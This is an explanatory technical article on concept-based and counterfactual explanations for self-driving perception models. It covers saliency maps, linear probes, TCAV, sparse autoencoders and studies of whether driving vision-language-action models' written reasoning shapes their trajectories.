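# Concept-based and counterfactual explanations for autonomous vehicle perception models

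## What perception models do and what the two kinds of explanation show

A self-driving vehicle relies on perception models, which are neural networks that turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into descriptions of the scene, such as the positions of nearby people and cars or a map of the drivable road. Training adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until its outputs are mostly right, so no one writes its rules by hand, and engineers can learn very little from reading the weights. Researchers in explainable AI try to describe, in terms people can follow, what a network responds to. Concept-based explanations link the network's internal activity to properties of the scene that people can name, such as "arm" or "left blinker on". Counterfactual explanations identify the smallest meaningful change to an input that would have changed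 the output.

Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out at a crossing, half hidden by a parked van, and the vehicle's perception model does not detect the pedestrian. Why did the model miss the pedestrian, and what would count as an explanation?

### From the camera to the brakes

In the conventional design, the camera image enters a chain of separate components. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) lists these as perception, localization, planning and control. The perception model detects the road surface and the objects on it. Localization determines the vehicle's position, mainly by satellite navigation. The planner picks a route, then a behaviour and a path. If a pedestrian is about to cross, the path ends at the stop line. The controller converts the path into steering and braking.

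The planner in this design works from the list of objects, not the image, so it cannot respond to the pedestrian if the list omits them. Later stages amplify perception errors, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) count among the main weaknesses of this design in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. But errors are also easier to trace in modular systems than in end-to-end ones, as Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*. An engineer can open the object list, see that the pedestrian is missing, and rule out the planner as the cause.

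End-to-end systems replace the chain with one network that maps sensor data to a path, or directly to steering commands. This network does not need to contain an object list. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) add a language model trained on both images and text, and many generate a sentence of reasoning before they output a trajectory. Hu and colleagues distinguish VLAs that do everything in one model from dual systems, in which a slow vision-language model provides guidance to a faster planner.

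Commercial systems in 2025 and 2026 mix these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a perception component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, their attributes and "embeddings", which are learned lists of numbers carrying information that no programmer chose in advance. A vision-language model runs alongside it for rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle next to a lane that is physically clear. A decoder combines the outputs of both to generate the trajectory, and a separate onboard layer checks it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the vision-language model does not drive alone because such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness.

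Tesla and Wayve present their systems as single end-to-end networks. The contrast is probably smaller than the marketing on either side suggests, which is the thesis of Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo also trains its components jointly, passing error signals back through all of them, so "end-to-end" can describe a way of training a system that still has modules. Waymo does keep an object list that its engineers can compare with the real scene. (All of this rests on the companies' own descriptions, which leave out most of the detail.)

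NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, a VLA with 34 billion parameters, takes input from up to seven cameras and outputs a trajectory with a written "chain of causation". 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) reports that at a September 2026 summit, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described compressing the model to about 2 billion parameters for use in cars. In the vehicle, a classical stack and a reasoning stack each propose a trajectory, and an arbitration layer picks one. Waymo similarly trains large "teacher" models and distills them into "student" models small enough to run on board. An explanation computed on the teacher may not hold for the student that drives the car.

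### Layers, activations and three kinds of output

A perception network processes an image in layers. The image enters as a grid of numbers, three colour values per pixel. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The results are the layer's activations. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each layer has a set of filters. A filter is a small pattern of weights that the network applies at every position in the image, so its activations form a coarse map of where the pattern occurs. Filters in early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers often respond to larger structures such as wheels or legs.

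Together, the activations of one layer form a single point in the latent space, which has one dimension per activation. Concept-based methods look for meaningful directions or regions in this space. Methods that locate a concept within the image usually assume that each position in the layer corresponds to the matching position in the image. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) points out that vision transformers, the newer architecture behind many current systems, break this direct link. Many older methods therefore need changes before they work on transformers.

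What a miss looks like depends on the model's task. A classifier assigns labels to a whole image, so here it would fail to output "pedestrian" for the scene. A segmentation model labels every pixel, and would give the pedestrian's silhouette the label of the van or the pavement. An object detector outputs a set of detections, each with a box $b$, a class $c$ and a confidence score $s$. It can miss the pedestrian by producing no box at all, by putting the box in the wrong place, or by giving a good box a score so low that the system discards it. To decide whether a box is in the right place, evaluators compute its intersection over union with the true box, that is, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

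$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A common rule accepts a detection if this value is at least 0.5.

### Where, what, and what would have changed it

A saliency map answers with a place. It is a heat map over the image, bright where the pixels had most influence on the output. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, used a method called D-RISE, which treats the detector as a black box. The procedure crops the image around a detected pedestrian with box $b_0$, hides random patches of the crop, and runs the detector again. It then scores how well the detection survived, taking the maximum over all "person" detections in the masked crop $x$:

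$$f(x) = \max_{(b,c,s)} \mathrm{IoU}(b, b_0)\, s$$

D-RISE applies 2,000 random masks to the image, then sums them, weighting each by its score. The result is brightest in areas that were visible when the model still detected the object.

This procedure starts from a detection, and the missed pedestrian has none. Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each of two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD, and kept only those the detector had found, which left 4,386 from PIE and 4,747 from JAAD. The study therefore excluded 27% of the PIE sample and 21% of the JAAD sample before computing any maps, even though the detector's confidence threshold was close to zero. One could apply the same procedure to the spot where a box ought to be, but the detector's response there would be near zero under almost every mask, so the map would show little.

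Even a good saliency map may not show which feature the model is using. If the map highlights the area around a pedestrian's legs, the model might be responding to the legs, to the white stripes behind them, or to the contrast between the two. Kuznietsov and colleagues add that a feature these methods rank as important doesn't necessarily cause the prediction, since one can often alter such a feature without changing the prediction.

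A concept-based explanation describes what the model represents. For the pedestrian behind the van, it might show that the activations at that spot strongly represent "van" but barely represent "leg". Or it might show that "person" is clearly represented in a middle layer but only weakly in the last one. An engineer might respond to the first finding by adding training images of half-covered people, and to the second by examining the later layers more closely. The concepts can go beyond the model's output labels. Lee and colleagues include object parts, colours, materials and whole-scene properties such as "sunny" among those researchers have looked for. A weakness of these explanations is that a network can represent a concept without using it for the decision in question.

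A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the output. For example, the model would have detected the pedestrian if the van had stood half a metre further back or the pedestrian's coat had been lighter. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) give an example for a complete driving model in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Removing a pedestrian from the scene changes the model's command from "Stop" to "Go", which identifies the pedestrian as the reason for stopping. Unlike a saliency map, a counterfactual works well when the model misses a pedestrian, because it identifies a change that would turn "no pedestrian" into "pedestrian". However, the changed image must be realistic, and finding one change that works does not rule out others.

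Researchers also often distinguish post hoc from built-in explanations, and local from global ones. A post hoc explanation comes from a method applied to a finished model. A built-in explanation comes from the model's own structure, for instance from a concept bottleneck, a layer whose units each stand for a named concept and through which the rest of the decision must pass. Kuznietsov and colleagues judge built-in explanations to be generally more trustworthy, but such explanations restrict which models one can use. A local explanation covers one input, as a counterfactual for a single image of a crossing does, while a global explanation describes the model across inputs. A concept vector, a direction in activation space along which a concept grows stronger, is usually global, though one can also measure how far a particular image lies along it.

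### Faithful, or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually determined the model's output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. It can be one without the other. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which depends on neither the model nor its training data, and found that they looked alike. A map that traces the outline of a pedestrian will therefore look convincing whether or not the network used the outline.

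Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for saliency maps. One replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the model on data with shuffled labels. If the saliency map stays much the same, it cannot reflect what the model learned. According to the summary in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activation maps by their influence on the output, passes both tests, while Guided Backpropagation fails. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight-randomization test depend on the data, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of that test.

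Another approach, deletion, measures faithfulness directly by removing the map's brightest pixels first and tracking how fast the detector's response falls. A small area under the response curve means the map highlighted pixels that the detection depended on. By this measure, Florez-Zela's D-RISE maps (mean area 0.112) were much more faithful than those of EigenCAM (0.350), a method that takes less computation and summarizes one layer's activations without targeting any particular detection.

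The area depends partly on the detector's initial response, however, because a curve that starts low encloses little area whatever the quality of the map. Florez-Zela found correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 between the two. In the PIE data, the area rose from 0.083 for the detector's least confident third of detections to 0.200 for the most confident third, which could be misread as explanations getting worse as confidence increased. Comparing only detections with similar initial responses removed most of this problem, but a difference between the two datasets remained, so a faithfulness score from one set of roads may not carry over to another. A more basic objection is that an image with blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may be a reaction to the blacking-out. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that the various metrics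 often rank methods differently, and that a deliberately absurd map called Fake-CAM can beat serious methods on some of them.

The gap between plausible and faithful explanations is easiest to see in VLAs, because their explanations are in fluent English. A model may write that it is slowing for a pedestrian on the crossing even if its trajectory doesn't depend on that sentence. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four driving VLAs while keeping the images fixed, and subtracted the effect of merely paraphrasing it. For AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning moved the trajectory about 3% as much as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it about 16% as much. Changing the meaning had a larger effect on Alpamayo-1.5,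 at 14% to 19%.

A model's text can match its action without causing it, and a reader who sees only the text and the action cannot tell whether it did. AutoVLA steered to the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes, even though the content of that text had little effect on its actions. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 scenes. The test checks only where the path ends, so it would count a slight nudge to the right on a road that bends left as a contradiction, and some of the 84 failures may be of this kind.

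Other studies disagree about whether Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affects its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) fed the model rationales for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration in the same scene and found no measurable influence on the trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a different benchmark, VLADriveBench, which ran the model in simulation and concluded that its reasoning does causally shape its actions. The studies used different interventions and settings, and it is hard to say which result would hold on a road. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) notes that reasoning can be functional, in that it improves the driving, without being faithful to how the model decides. Better driving scores after adding a reasoning step are therefore weak evidence that the reasoning explains the model's decisions.

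### Origins and data

Concept-based explanation of vision models took shape in 2017 and 2018. In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection, which compares each filter's activation map with human-drawn outlines of concepts and names the filter after the best match. But networks tend to spread information over many filters, so in 2018 Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec and the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues used weighted combinations of filters instead. Lee and colleagues describe this approach as the basis of nearly all later post hoc methods that start from labelled concepts.

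Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions about people, with European data-protection law in mind. An applicant refused a loan, for example, learns what income would have led the bank to approve it, without anyone having to examine the model's internals. A camera image consists of pixels and has no labelled fields such as income, so methods for driving scenes had to become much more elaborate.

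Research on driving models draws on a handful of shared resources:

- BDD100K contains 100,000 driving videos from the United States, with labels for objects, lanes and drivable road.
- BDD-OIA takes clips from that collection and adds the actions open to the driver (forward, stop, left, right) along with reasons from a fixed list of 21.
- KITTI holds camera and lidar recordings from in and around Karlsruhe in Germany.
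- Virtual KITTI 2 recreates five KITTI sequences in a game engine, with variants such as fog, rain and sunset.
- nuScenes offers 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, with cameras, lidar and radar covering all directions.
- nuPlan collects over a thousand hours of human driving in four cities, for training and testing planners.
- CARLA is an open-source driving simulator, in which a researcher can move the pedestrian half a metre and run the same scene again.

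## Finding a concept in a trained model's activations

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian who is hidden behind a van except for one leg, and an engineer wants to know whether the detector registered the leg. The detector has no output for legs, but if some layer's activations differ consistently between images with and without a visible leg, a small model called a probe can learn to predict from them whether a leg is visible. If the probe is linear, its weights give a concept vector. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces probing to Alain and Bengio, who in 2016 used linear classifiers to measure how well successive layers of an image network separated its classes.

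### From labelled examples to a vector

The engineer first picks a concept. People must be able to label it consistently, which probably rules out "danger", and it should be something whose absence from the activations would matter. Body parts suit pedestrian detectors because they may be all that is visible of a half-hidden person.

The next step is to collect examples with and without the concept. The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. If every image with a leg also shows a pavement and the others don't, the probe may learn to detect pavements instead of legs, so the two sets should come from similar streets, cameras and lighting. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, found that it helped greatly to label "hard negatives", examples that the half-trained probe confidently but wrongly accepts.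 In driving data, neighbouring frames of one recording are nearly identical, so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can score well by memorizing the street. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, therefore kept entire recordings out of training for their probes on end-to-end driving models.

The engineer then picks a layer, runs every example through the model without changing its weights, and saves that layer's activations $a$. A linear probe turns them into a probability that the concept is present:

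$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary between "leg" and "no leg", so the score rises fastest in the direction of $w$. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the concept vector.

A more powerful probe, such as a deep network attached to an early layer, could learn to detect legs by itself, so its success would show little about the model under study. Lee and colleagues note that nonlinear probes exist but make the link between concept and activations harder to interpret. However, a linear probe can miss a concept that the model stores nonlinearly, so its failure is weaker evidence that the concept is absent than its success is that the concept is present.

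### A layer with two channels

Imagine a layer with only two channels. Its mean activation is $(3, 1)$ over images with a pedestrian and $(1, 1)$ over images without. The simplest concept vector is the difference of the means:

$$(3,1) - (1,1) = (2,0) \;\longrightarrow\; (1,0) \text{ after scaling to length 1}$$

The first channel rises when a pedestrian is present, and the second does not change. A new image's score is the projection of its activation onto $(1,0)$, and the threshold is 2, the midpoint between the groups. An image with activation $(2.6, 3)$ scores 2.6, so it counts as containing a pedestrian.

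A trained probe may disagree. Suppose both channels also rise with the brightness of the scene, so that within each group they have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the scatter is roughly bell-shaped, a logistic probe with enough data approaches the direction

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0) \;\propto\; (1, -0.8)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the two means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each group. On this scale the midpoint is $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$, and the same image scores only $2.6 - 2.4 = 0.2$, so it counts as empty. The probe has the better case here. In a bright scene where the second channel reads 3, the first would average 2.6 with no pedestrian at all.

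The trained probe detects the concept better, but the difference of means better describes how the activations move when a pedestrian appears. The probe's weight of $-0.8$ on the second channel subtracts brightness, and doesn't show that the channel is evidence against a pedestrian in the model.

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) applied a method related to the difference of means to models that forecast how road users will move. They computed the differences in activations between opposing examples, such as left and right turns, and used the main direction among these differences as the concept vector.

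### Which layer, and whether to keep positions

Early layers have the finer grid, while late layers are more likely to hold something as large as a leg and sit closer to the output. But a late layer may have lost distinctions that the task didn't need. Zhao and colleagues saw this in a segmentation model that only had to separate road, small obstacles and background. They trained probes for "dog" and for "bobby car", a toy car that children ride, and checked the 50 image patches that each probe ranked highest. With the segmentation model's activations, about 50% of the patches for "dog" and 40% for "bobby car" were right. With activations from VGG-16, a general image classifier, the figures were about 90% and 70%. (VGG-16 was also the better-trained network, so the narrow task may not be the entire reason.)

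It makes sense to train the same probe at several layers and compare the results. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful baseline, a probe on the raw input. The driving policies it studies take a map and the positions of nearby vehicles as input, not camera images, and the probes predict which of 64 squares a neighbouring vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later. Some of this is easy to predict from the raw input, so only the improvement over the raw-input probe counts as something the policy has learned to represent. In a policy trained to imitate human drivers, this improvement grew until the training set reached about 10,000 scenes and then levelled off. For models that take camera images, a linear probe on pixels would fail at almost any concept, so a probe on an early layer is probably a more demanding baseline.

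The engineer must also decide whether to keep the positions of the activations. The layer that Zhao and colleagues chose in the segmentation model has 512 channels on a 32 × 64 grid, or 1,048,576 activations per image. A probe on all of them has over a million weights. With a few hundred examples, it can separate almost any two sets by chance, and it may tie the concept to particular places in the image. Pooling avoids this by averaging each channel over the grid, which leaves 512 numbers. Averaging works for rain or darkness, which affect the whole image. A distant leg might cover two of the 2,048 grid positions, so it would shift the average by only a thousandth of its local effect. Taking each channel's maximum preserves small features better but still discards their positions.

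### Masks that show where the concept is

For detectors and segmentation models, researchers usually keep the grid and apply one probe at every position. This is a 1×1 convolution, which uses a single set of weights, one per channel, to score each grid position from that position's activations alone. In the two-channel example, with weights $(1,0)$ and offset $-2$, a position with activation $(3,1)$ gets $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ and one with $(1,1)$ gets $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. The scores form a coarse mask, which researchers enlarge to the size of the image and threshold at 0.5. The detector's weights stay frozen, so the probe cannot alter its behaviour.

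Training such a probe takes outlines of the concept in place of yes-or-no labels. Because a leg fills very few pixels, a probe that predicts "no leg" everywhere is right almost everywhere. The Dice loss counters this by rewarding overlap between the true mask $M$ and the predicted mask $\hat M$:

$$L = 1 - \frac{2\sum M \hat M}{\sum M + \sum \hat M}$$

An empty prediction gets the worst possible loss under this formula, however many background pixels it labels correctly. Ordinary cross-entropy, though, distorts the mask's confidence values less. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) switched to it for that reason in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, where they fed the masks into logical rules.

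### Body parts and the size of a person

*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021), an early study of pedestrian concepts, uses both the Dice loss and the 1×1 masks. Schwalbe looked for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in the activations of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 and of Mask R-CNN, a much larger object detector. The study used images from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had marked people's joints. Schwalbe drew lines between the joints, or dots on them, to make approximate masks of the body parts.

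Net2Vec, the 2018 method on which this work builds, did badly on body parts. Its average overlap with the true masks was below 0.05, a score that marking the entire image as "arm" can match. The fix was mostly to change the training settings, including using the Dice loss, smaller batches and a different optimizer. With these changes the probes worked well, except for hands and feet in the two small networks. Mask R-CNN gave the best masks, and late layers generally beat early ones despite their coarse grids. The similarities between concept vectors also made sense. By cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, "hand" was close to "arm" and "foot" to "leg", while "eye" was furthest from the rest.

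Schwalbe then asked whether a network represents the leg of a distant person differently from that of a near one. If it did, a safety engineer would have to check each distance separately. The photographs don't record distance, so Schwalbe estimated each person's height in the image from the lengths of visible limbs and typical body proportions, which was possible for about 46% of the annotated people. Schwalbe then sorted these people into three categories by their height relative to the image: "far" (0.2 to 0.38), "middle" (0.38 to 0.71) and "close" (0.71 to 1.33). Each body part had over 10,000 training examples per category and at least 300 for testing.

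Probes trained on all sizes did about equally well in each size category, after allowing for the fact that errors on small objects lower the overlap measure more. Probes trained on a single category sometimes did worse, even on that category, which suggests that the network shares information across sizes. In the best layers, the vectors for single sizes had cosine similarities above 0.7 with the vector for all sizes, and the vector for "far" differed most from it. Schwalbe concluded that the representation is mostly independent of size.

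That conclusion is reasonable for the sizes tested, but those sizes leave out the people who matter most on a road. On a front camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view, the image height of a 1.7-metre person falls below a fifth of the image width at about 7 metres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in half a second, so Schwalbe's "far" people are close by a driver's standards. The measure's bias against small objects also makes it hard to tell a real weakness at long range from an artefact of scoring.

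### Concepts that nobody listed in advance

Supervised probes find only the concepts an engineer chose in advance, while unsupervised methods search the activations for recurring patterns. One approach cuts images into patches, runs each patch through the model, and groups patches with similar activations. Someone then has to name each group, and Lee and colleagues warn that some groups will make no sense to a person.

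Zhao and colleagues' tool, ConceptExtract, combines such a search with supervised probes. It displays image patches with similar activations close together and colours each patch by how often the model got its pixels wrong. When users spot a suspicious pattern, they mark a few patches with it and a few without, and the tool trains a probe. The probe ranks the remaining patches, the users correct its mistakes, and the cycle repeats. In the tool's standard setting, four rounds take 22 positive and 22 negative examples.

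The team tried it on the segmentation model mentioned above, which detects lost cargo and other small obstacles on the road. They sampled 2,533 patches from over 4 million, and about 1,000 of the sampled patches contained lost cargo. While browsing, a user noticed that the model sometimes missed an object in the shadow of a tree. To check whether this was a coincidence, the user trained a "shadow" probe, retrieved the images that it ranked highest, and found that the model did worse on these than on images with other concepts.

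The team then darkened parts of training images with artificial shadows across the cargo and trained the model further. Overlap with the true masks (IoU) changed as follows, in percent:

| Model | Class | Before | With artificial shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-FCN (the model studied) | lost cargo | 50.6 | 53.1 |
| DenseNet-FCN | road | 75.8 | 83.6 |
| DeepLabV3+ (a second model) | lost cargo | 57.4 | 58.6 |
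| DeepLabV3+ | road | 82.8 | 82.8 |

This is a good example of a concept leading to a repair, though the repair brought only a modest gain for the cargo itself. The largest gain was on the road surface, and only in the weaker model. The comparison also has no control, such as the same amount of extra training with random brightness changes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from identifying shadows in particular.

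### Factorization and sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each patch in one group, but a patch can show a wheel and a shadow together. Matrix factorization allows such mixtures. Stack the activations into a matrix $A$ with one row per position and one column per channel, and approximate it as

$$A \approx HW, \qquad H_{ij} \ge 0,\; W_{ij} \ge 0$$

Each row of $W$ is a candidate concept vector, and the matching column of $H$ gives how strongly that concept is present at each position. Because no entry in either matrix is negative, concepts can only be added together, so they tend to correspond to parts of objects. The engineer chooses the number of concepts in advance. Simple clustering is the special case in which each row of $H$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

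Factorization with a small number of concepts breaks down when a layer stores more concepts than it has channels. A two-channel layer could hold three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, and one could still tell them apart as long as they rarely occurred together. Sparse autoencoders aim at this situation. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers and learns to rebuild it. As *Position* (2025) explains, a sparse one may use more numbers than the input has, but only a few of them can be nonzero at once. In a common version,

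$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(Ea), \qquad \hat a = Dz$$

where $E$ and $D$ are learned matrices and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training minimizes $\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2$. Each column of $D$ is a direction in activation space, so every unit of $z$ supplies a candidate concept vector, which still needs a name. Researchers first used the method widely on language models, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) carried it over to vision transformers.

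### Driving models in 2026

Researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving models in 2026, and both teams discussed here believed their work was new. Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS and iPad, two models that score many candidate trajectories and pick the best. They took activations from the layer just before the scoring step, reasoning that this layer summarizes all the model's information about the scene and feeds directly into the decision.

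The size of the autoencoder was a compromise. The one for GTRS had 256 units, with 64 active at a time. With 1,024 units, information about the car's own speed and acceleration spread over several units, and larger dictionaries were expected to memorize individual scenes more. But having a quarter of all units active at once is not very sparse. The reconstruction captured 99.5% of the variance in the activations, yet inserting it into the model lowered a composite driving score from 0.524 to 0.497, so the missing 0.5% evidently affected the driving.

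Motzkus and Bernhard tried to name each unit by looking at the scenes that activated it most, grouping it with units that behaved alike, and tracing its activity back to regions of the camera image. One unit responded to yellow road markings at left turns. Several responded to a car ahead, depending on its distance, type or colour. Many units had no clear meaning, and the traced regions could mislead, for example when a unit responded to lighting or to the car's own speed. Removing inputs one at a time gave a more concrete result. In iPad, no unit's activation changed when the rear camera's image was removed, so the model had apparently learned not to use that camera.

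Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained autoencoders on their own planner, which uses one front camera. Units that tended to fire in the same scenes formed four clusters, which matched left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the intended route (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy.

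This number should be expected to be high, because the planner receives the intended route as an input. The accuracies for the separate classes (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right) also imply that roughly 80% to 90% of the scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would do fairly well. A more informative test recombined images, routes and past motion to see which of them the units depended on. The image alone explained 14.3% of the units' variation, and its interactions with the other inputs explained a further 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds or so came from the route and the car's own motion.

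Both studies are therefore more informative about planning than about perception. An engineer investigating why a model missed a pedestrian might look for the concept "leg", but this is awkward in a layer that mixes the image with speed and route.

Few studies have looked for concepts in lidar models. *FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) factorized the activations of lidar detectors into 64 concepts. It used a 3D layer because the later bird's-eye-view layer, which represents the scene from above, yields only flat maps. Averaged over many objects, the results were plausible. One detector located cars mainly by points at their four corners, and pedestrians by the head and shoulders. But the method adds the 64 concepts together before displaying them, so its output is closer to a saliency map than to a list of named concepts. *InfoCons* (2025) also looks for critical concepts in point clouds,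 but it does so in classifiers, which don't have to find objects in a street scene.

Video has received even less attention. Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that the first concept studies of video models still looked for objects rather than patterns of movement. A concept such as "about to step off the kerb" exists only across several frames, so a probe trained on single images cannot find it.

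## Testing whether a concept was found and whether the model uses it

A probe that detects legs with 95% accuracy on unfamiliar streets may still be responding to something that usually appears with legs, such as pavement. Engineers can check for this by comparing images that differ only in the concept, or by moving the same object to new surroundings. Even if the probe does respond to legs, the detector's output may not depend on them. To find out whether the model uses the concept, engineers have to measure or change the concept's representation inside the model and track the output.

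### The TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known measure of use, TCAV, which stands for "testing with concept activation vectors". It estimates whether the output would rise if the activations moved a little way along the concept vector. Let $a(x)$ be a layer's activations for input $x$, let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for class $k$, and let $v$ be the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative

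$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \varepsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

and the TCAV score is the share of the images $X_k$ of class $k$ for which it is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

In the two-channel layer from the previous section, the difference of means gave the concept vector $(1, 0)$ for "pedestrian". Suppose that for one image the gradient of the pedestrian score is $(0.5, -2)$. The derivative along the concept vector is

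$$(0.5, -2) \cdot (1, 0) = 0.5$$

so a small step of length $\varepsilon$ along the vector raises the score by about $0.5\varepsilon$. If the derivative is positive for 70 of 100 pedestrian images, the TCAV score is 0.7. The sizes of the derivatives play no role. If the output rose slightly for those 70 images and fell steeply for the other 30, the TCAV score would still be 0.7.

The result also depends on how the engineer obtained the vector. The logistic probe's direction was $(1, -0.8)$, or about $(0.78, -0.62)$ when scaled to length 1. For an image with gradient $(0.5, 2)$, the derivative is 0.5 along the difference of means but about $-0.9$ along the probe's direction. The difference of means is arguably the better choice because it describes how the activations move when a pedestrian appears.

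A high score is weak evidence by itself, because even a random set of images yields a vector, and that vector can score high. If the gradient is nearly the same for every image, almost any direction raises the output for nearly all images or for nearly none, so random vectors score close to 1 or 0. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe many times, typically 500, with a different random set of negative examples each time, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors. In Kim and colleagues' original experiments, the test rejected a spurious "dotted" vector that had scored high for zebras. But a concept can pass the test without being important. If the scores of 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1,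 the standard error of their mean is about 0.0045, so even a mean of 0.52 differs significantly from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV scores where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks to recognize zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned pictures, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it had relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, close to chance.

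These experiments used classifiers, but when a detector misses a pedestrian, there may be no final box whose score can be tested. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) instead use the raw boxes, before the detector discards those that have low scores or overlap with better ones. They pick the raw box that best overlaps the pedestrian's location and compute the derivative of its class score. For the pedestrian behind the van, a positive derivative along "leg" would mean that a slightly stronger "leg" signal would have raised the score. It wouldn't show that a realistic increase would have been enough for a detection, since the derivative describes only a very small step.

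### Eight sets of near-identical scenes

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, a 2026 study by Theodoridis and colleagues, covers both questions for models small enough to run in a car. It tests five models with under 4 billion parameters. Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are general-purpose. VST, tested in two training variants, specializes in spatial reasoning, and DriveFusionQA specializes in driving. In each, a vision encoder turns patches of the image into activations, a projector converts these into the language model's input format, and the language model writes the answer.

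The team used the CARLA simulator to produce images that are identical except for one concept. There are eight sets, two for each of four concepts:

- presence: whether a pedestrian, or a traffic barrel, is ahead
- count: how many pedestrians, or barrels, are ahead, from zero to four
- spatial relation: which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is walking on
- orientation: whether a pedestrian, or a bicycle, is moving left or right

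The object stands 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres away, except that the roadside pedestrian starts at 10 metres because the camera would not see it at 5. Each class has 500 images per distance. In most sets, 400 of these come from eight CARLA towns and are for training, 50 from a ninth town are for choosing the training settings, and 50 from a tenth are for testing, so a probe can't succeed by memorizing streets. Theodoridis and colleagues trained separate probes for every layer and distance, repeated the training ten times, and averaged the results.

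They report chance-corrected accuracy, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. With observed accuracy $p$ and chance accuracy $c$, it is

$$p' = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

with negative values set to 0. A probe that is right 75% of the time on a left-or-right question scores 0.5, or 50%.

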